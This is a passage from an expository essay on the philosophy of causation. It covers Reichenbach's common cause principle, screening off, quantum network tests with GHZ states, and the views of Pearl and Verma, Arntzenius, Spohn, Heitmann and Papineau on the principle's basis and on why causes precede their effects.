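The coordination principle would add little if it followed from principles physicists already accept. One is **no-signalling**, the principle that only a variable's causal past can influence it. Another is **independence**, the principle that variables with no common cause are uncorrelated, which is the contrapositive of Reichenbach's principle.

The companion paper constructs a theory that satisfies both but breaks the coordination principle. The theory consists of four sources, six stations, four measurements and a rule that gives the probabilities for every way of connecting them. Measurements connected as in the four-party network all give the same random result, while a measurement connected in any other way always gives 0. Nothing in the theory can copy what a source sends, so the rewiring that leads to a contradiction in quantum theory is impossible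 here.

The table shows which assumptions rule out perfect agreement on a random result. Replication means one can build more copies of the sources and devices and connect them differently.

| Arrangement | Reichenbach's principle for pairs | No-signalling, independence and replication | Quantum theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties with no common source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Triangle | No | Yes | Yes |
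| Four parties, each source reaching three | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same with stations | No | No | Yes |

The constructed theory is artificial, and nothing suggests nature follows it. But one consistent example is enough to show that the coordination principle doesn't follow from the other principles. The example doesn't show that every reasonable theory must obey the principle, which remains a proposal about what should count as reasonable.

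### What an experiment could certify

If four parties' results violate the inequality, either all four results share a common cause or quantum theory does not describe the experiment. Sending the same random bit to all four parties is an easy way to produce a violation. The violation shows that a common cause exists, but not whether that cause is classical or quantum.

Centeno and colleagues certify a quantum common cause using the four-particle **GHZ state**, an entangled state whose particles all give 0 or all give 1 when measured in one way. They prove that producing this state requires a quantum common cause, even if all the parties also share classical random bits.

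Their test combines this agreement with the CHSH value S. In quantum theory, S² for A and B plus four times the square of A's correlation with D can't exceed 8. If the four parties nearly always agree, the chain of pairs makes A and D agree in the rewired network too, which limits S for A and B. Particles in a GHZ state exceed that limit because they have both perfect agreement and S = 2√2. The test still works if up to about 5.8% of the state is random noise.

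According to Centeno and colleagues, recent experiments with four photons reach the required quality, but the experimenters keep only the runs in which every party detects a photon. This selection can produce correlations like those from a common cause, as it did when we kept only the coin tosses that matched. A convincing test needs a source that signals a successful GHZ state independently of the measurements. Physicists have built such sources for three photons but not yet for four.

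These experiments rely on quantum theory, so they can't test whether the coordination principle holds more generally. The principle forbids only perfect agreement, which no finite experiment can establish. Centeno and colleagues are looking for a version that limits imperfect agreement in any reasonable theory, but they don't yet know what would justify a particular limit.

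## Why the principle holds where it does, and its direction in time

Tainted food screens off the two actors' illnesses from each other, but Cartwright's factory does not screen off the chemical from the pollutant. A theorem that Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma published in 1991 explains the difference.

Suppose that each variable in a loop-free causal graph is a deterministic function of its parents and its own disturbance. The theorem is that the causal Markov condition holds if the disturbances are all independent of one another.

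### The proof

For a common cause C with two effects, the functions are

A = f(C, u) and B = g(C, v),

where u and v are the disturbances, and C, u and v are independent of one another. If we hold C fixed at some value c, A depends only on u, and B only on v. Knowing C tells us nothing about u or v, so they are still independent among the cases where C = c. A and B are therefore independent in those cases too, which means that

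p(A and B | c) = p(A | c) p(B | c).

For the troupe, let u and v be random numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the states of the two actors' bodies that night. An actor falls ill if their number is below 0.8 when the food is bad, or below 0.1 when it is good. This reproduces all the probabilities in the example. If the same number applied to both actors, they would always fall ill together, just as the factory's two products always appear together.

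The proof for larger graphs is also short. For any variable X, the other variables that X does not affect are functions of disturbances other than X's own, so X's disturbance is independent of all of them together. Once we fix X's parents, X depends only on its own disturbance, so the rest of those variables give no further information about X.

The functions can take any form. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, finds it remarkable that correlations and independences alone can therefore reveal that one thing causes another, even if we know nothing about how large the effect is.

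### Is the theorem circular?

The usual reason for expecting independent disturbances is that the graph includes every common cause of its variables. If something outside the graph affected both disturbances, u and v, it would be a missing common cause of A and B, and so would u if it affected v. If no common cause is missing, u and v therefore have no causal connection. But to conclude from this that they are independent, we need Reichenbach's principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it would be inaccurate to justify the principle by the causal Markov condition, since both rest on comparable assumptions.

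This is correct, but the theorem, like the classical argument of Allen and colleagues, still shows that anyone who accepts that causally unconnected things are uncorrelated, and that causes determine their effects, must also accept screening off.

This argument fails without determinism. We can still write a chancy effect as a function by adding a disturbance that represents how the chance event turns out. Papineau (2022), in *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, calls such equations "pseudodeterministic". But two such disturbances may be correlated even though nothing causes the correlation. If we wrote these equations for entangled particles, the disturbances would not be independent.

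### Disorder among the molecules

To avoid the circle, we need a reason for independence that doesn't depend on causes. The philosopher Paul Horwich proposed a physical reason in 1987, and David Papineau had suggested a similar one in 1985. If the disturbances are microscopic details, such as the exact positions and velocities of molecules, and these details were thoroughly disordered to begin with, they should be uncorrelated.

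In the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Arntzenius objects that disorder does not make all microscopic quantities independent. If microscopic quantities u and v are independent, their sum and difference are just as microscopic but generally depend on each other.

His own version relies on separation in space. In statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure through the motions of particles, disorder means that all the microscopic states compatible with a region's large-scale state are equally probable. Suppose one region could be in any of 4 microscopic states and a distant region in any of 6. Each of the 24 combinations then has probability 1/24, which equals 1/4 × 1/6, so the regions' microscopic states are independent. Sums and differences don't affect this result, because they combine details from both regions.

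After the two actors have eaten, whether each falls ill depends on processes in separate bodies, so the food screens off their illnesses from each other. Arntzenius adds that we should describe the common cause as it is when the two processes separate, not much earlier. "The factory is running" may describe the cause at too early a stage, before the reaction has succeeded or failed.

This explanation also allows for the principle's exceptions. The equal probabilities apply only to states that the laws of physics permit, so they are compatible with a law that ties the charge in a region to the field on its surface. They also don't determine the probabilities of measurement results for a given quantum state. In a flock, the birds keep affecting one another, so their movements never become separate processes. Arntzenius concludes that the truth of common-cause principles is "approximate and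 derivative, not fundamental".

That seems the best explanation of why the principle works as well as it does. It still assumes independence, because treating all 24 combinations as equally probable makes the two regions independent. But the assumption has support outside the debate about causes, since physicists use it successfully to predict how gases and other large systems behave.

### Barriers and whole pasts

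The physicists Oliver Penrose and Ian Percival proposed a different principle in 1962, two years before Bell's theorem. They started from the idea that a system isolated throughout its past is uncorrelated with the rest of the universe. Hardly any system has been isolated for that long, so they replaced isolation with a barrier.

Let A and B be two separate regions of spacetime, and let C be a third region, placed so that nothing travelling at or below the speed of light could reach both A and B from a single point without entering C. According to Penrose and Percival's **law of conditional independence**, the states of A and B are independent given the complete state of C.

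C only has to intercept every influence that could reach both A and B, and need not contain a common cause. But it must extend back to the beginning of time, so nobody could record its complete state. Arntzenius points out that neither Reichenbach's principle nor the causal Markov condition follows from this law. The law also fails for entangled particles if the measurement settings are independent of the state of C, because it then implies Bell's bound of 2, which the particles' correlations can exceed.

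Spohn instead derives screening off from a definition of causes and his condition that simultaneous variables are independent given their whole past. On this definition, an event is a direct cause of a later one if it raises the later event's probability when we hold fixed everything else that happened before the later event. Other causes act through chains of direct ones. The proof adds the variables one by one in chronological order and shows that screening off still holds at each step.

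Pearl and Verma's theorem requires each variable to be determined by its parents and its disturbance. Spohn's proof instead assumes that every combination of the variables' values has a positive probability. But his condition on simultaneous variables rules out the factory from the start, much as the assumption of independent disturbances does.

### Why causes come first

Spohn's proof takes the order of time as given, and Penrose and Percival's law treats the past differently from the future but does not explain why. The difference between past and future needs explaining because the laws of classical mechanics allow every process to run backwards.

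One could avoid the question by defining the cause as whichever of two connected events comes first. Heitmann (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, argues against this with an example of Simpson's paradox:

| | Recovered without the drug | Recovered with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 93% | 87% |
| High blood pressure | 73% | 69% |
| All patients | 78% | 83% |

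If blood pressure affects who takes the drug, we should compare patients with similar blood pressure, and we find that the drug does harm. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, we should compare all patients, and we find that it helps. So what would happen if everyone took the drug depends on the direction of causation, and we can ask this question without mentioning which event came first.

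Heitmann concludes that causes precede their effects because of contingent facts about our world. He derives both this direction in time and the causal Markov condition from statistical mechanics and the assumption that the universe began in a highly ordered state.

### Forks open to the future

Suppose A and B are correlated. If an earlier event meets Reichenbach's four conditions and no later event does, the three events form a fork **open to the future**. If only a later event meets them, the fork is **open to the past**. If both an earlier and a later event meet them, the fork is **closed**. Reichenbach claimed that our world contains a great many forks open to the future and few or none open to the past. He proposed to base the direction from cause to effect on this difference. According to Sober and Barrett, he also used a causal asymmetry of this kind to explain why we know more about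 the past than the future.

The troupe example shows why a common effect usually fails to screen off its causes. Suppose the theatre cancels a show when both leads are ill, and only then. Shows go ahead on 927 nights in 1,000. Each lead is ill on 97 of those nights, so if their illnesses were independent on those nights, both would be ill on about 10 of them. But they are never both ill on those nights, so whether the show goes ahead does not screen off their illnesses from each other.

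Reichenbach connected this asymmetry with the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of a closed system never decreases. He argued that if we find such a system in an orderly, low-entropy state, we can infer that something outside put it in that state before it was closed off.

The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outcomes. If we fix the separate probabilities of A and B, the entropy of their four combinations is highest when A and B are independent. For the two actors it is 1.26 bits, but it would be 1.32 bits if their illnesses were independent. A correlation is therefore like an orderly state, and Reichenbach thought we should look for the explanation of both in the past.

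According to the current encyclopedia entry, this is only a formal analogy, although Reichenbach tried to derive the principle and the second law from the same basis. The four combinations of illness and health are not a closed system whose entropy must increase.

Horwich objects that we often infer a past event for reasons that have little to do with entropy. When we see a city in ruins, we infer that someone bombed it, although rubble has more entropy than intact buildings. This refutes the idea that only low entropy points to a past interaction. Low entropy can still be evidence of one, since intact buildings are good evidence of builders.

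Spohn raises a more basic difficulty for defining the direction of time through probabilities. The chance of an event can change until the event happens or fails to happen, and from then on it is 1 or 0. If the probabilities in the forks are chances of this kind, they presuppose a direction of time.

### Later events that screen off

In *Physics and common causes* (1990), Arntzenius argues that the principle is false in classical statistical mechanics. His argument relies on determinism, meaning that the exact state of the world at one time fixes its exact state at every other time. Different states on Thursday would therefore lead to different states on Saturday.

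Suppose the actors eat on Thursday and may fall ill on Friday. Let D be the event that the state of the world on Saturday is one that follows from a possible Thursday state in which the food is tainted. D happens exactly when the food was tainted, so it also meets all four of Reichenbach's conditions. We can construct such a later event for any earlier event that screens off a correlation, so every fork that seems open to the future is closed.

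The natural reply is that D is not a real event. The states with tainted food share a simple feature, but by Saturday the actors may be well again and the leftovers gone, and only an extremely complicated condition on countless particles would pick out the states that evolved from them. In *The Common Cause Principle*, Arntzenius himself says such later events are generally "very complex and unnatural".

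The principle needs some restriction of this kind anyway. In a deterministic world, the particles on Thursday meet some condition exactly when the leading man will fall ill, and another exactly when the leading lady will. Together these two conditions screen off the illnesses from each other, whatever the actors ate. If we counted the two conditions together as a common cause, every correlation in such a world would have a common cause.

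However, statistical mechanics gives no general reason why the earlier event should always be the natural one, and Arntzenius found a counterexample to one attempt to make the reply precise. Cleopatra's poisoned goblets are another problem, because the natural event that screens off the reddening of the slaves' hands is their death, which comes later. This problem would remain even if death and the reddening did not always happen together, so the example is not trivial. If each hand of a poisoned slave turned red with an independent probability of 0.9, death would still screen off the reddening of one hand from that of the other without coinciding with either.

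Such later events violate faithfulness but not the causal Markov condition. If D were among the variables, researchers using a discovery method that assumes faithfulness would conclude that D caused at least one of the illnesses.

Arntzenius suggests that indeterminism might save the principle. He also proposes that any account of causes in terms of probabilities should use only probabilities that stay the same when the initial conditions become more or less common. These are the probabilities of effects given their causes. In the troupe example, bad food gives an actor a 0.8 probability of illness however often the food is bad, but the probability that an ill actor ate bad food rises from 0.47 to 0.89 when the share of nights with bad food rises from a tenth to a half.

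### Direction from colliders

Forks are also a poor guide to direction because chains imply the same independences. A fork is open only if no suitable later event exists, and a finite list of variables cannot rule one out. A collider, by contrast, produces a distinctive pattern in just three variables. The encyclopedia concludes that Reichenbach would have done better to use colliders.

Colliders can also settle the direction of other arrows. Suppose parental income screens off private schooling from exam results, so that income could be their common cause or a link in a chain between them. Papineau points out that if one further variable is correlated only with schooling and another only with exam results, the arrows must run from income to both schooling and results, assuming faithfulness and no missing common causes. In principle, further variables could always settle such questions, but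 whether they exist is an empirical matter.

Even an outside influence on one variable may not reveal the direction of causation. Stern and Eva (2025) point out in *Causal Direction in Causal Bayes Nets* that an outside cause of X can be independent of Y whether X causes Y or Y causes X. For instance, suppose X records both the colour and the brightness of a lamp, and the outside cause affects only the colour. If Y is connected only with the brightness, we can't use the outside cause to learn whether Y affects the brightness or the brightness affects Y.

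### Causation as independent disturbances

Papineau's recent work bases causal direction on the disturbances, an idea he traces to Herbert Simon and others in the 1950s and 1960s. In his 2025 paper, he proposes that X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of deterministic laws with independent disturbances.

In one of his examples, weight and anxiety both raise blood pressure. In a simple version,

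blood pressure = weight + anxiety + e,

where weight, anxiety and e are independent and have equal variances. We can rearrange the equation to put weight on the left, or anxiety, as though blood pressure caused both:

- weight = blood pressure − (anxiety + e)
- anxiety = blood pressure − (weight + e)

These equations describe the same facts, but the disturbances are now the terms in brackets, which have a correlation of 0.5 because both contain e. On Papineau's view, this correlation is why the rearranged equations misrepresent the causal order.

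If Papineau is right about causation, Reichenbach's principle follows for all variables that such laws govern. He excludes correlations from trends, selection and entanglement because no system of this kind produces them. His account also covers effects that cancel. If birth-control pills directly caused some blood clots but prevented exactly as many by preventing pregnancies, pills and clots would be uncorrelated, but under the laws the pills would still be a cause of clots.

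This avoids the charge of circularity by making independence part of what causation is. It leaves the question of why the world contains so many systems of laws with independent disturbances. In 2025, Papineau answered that explanations of heat flow and similar processes rely on very similar structures, so such structures are probably common throughout nature. This puts his view close to Arntzenius's.

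In 2022 he suggested that the disturbances come from quantum events that take on definite outcomes when they interact with unrelated large objects. These outcomes always come after the indefinite states, which might explain why causes come before their effects. But the suggestion assumes that unrelated objects produce independent outcomes, which is again close to the principle itself.

His definition also counts some variables as causes when they are not. If two variables have a joint normal distribution, we can write either as a function of the other plus an independent disturbance. In 2022 Papineau proposed requiring that the equations still have independent disturbances when we extend them to further correlated variables. He expects only the correct causal order to meet this requirement.

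Papineau would exclude other false causes because they do not come from genuine laws or because they blur the line between large-scale and microscopic quantities. This raises the same difficulty as calling D unnatural, since we need to draw the line without relying on knowledge of the causes. He tentatively suggests counting a quantity as large-scale if it displays lawlike behaviour of its own.
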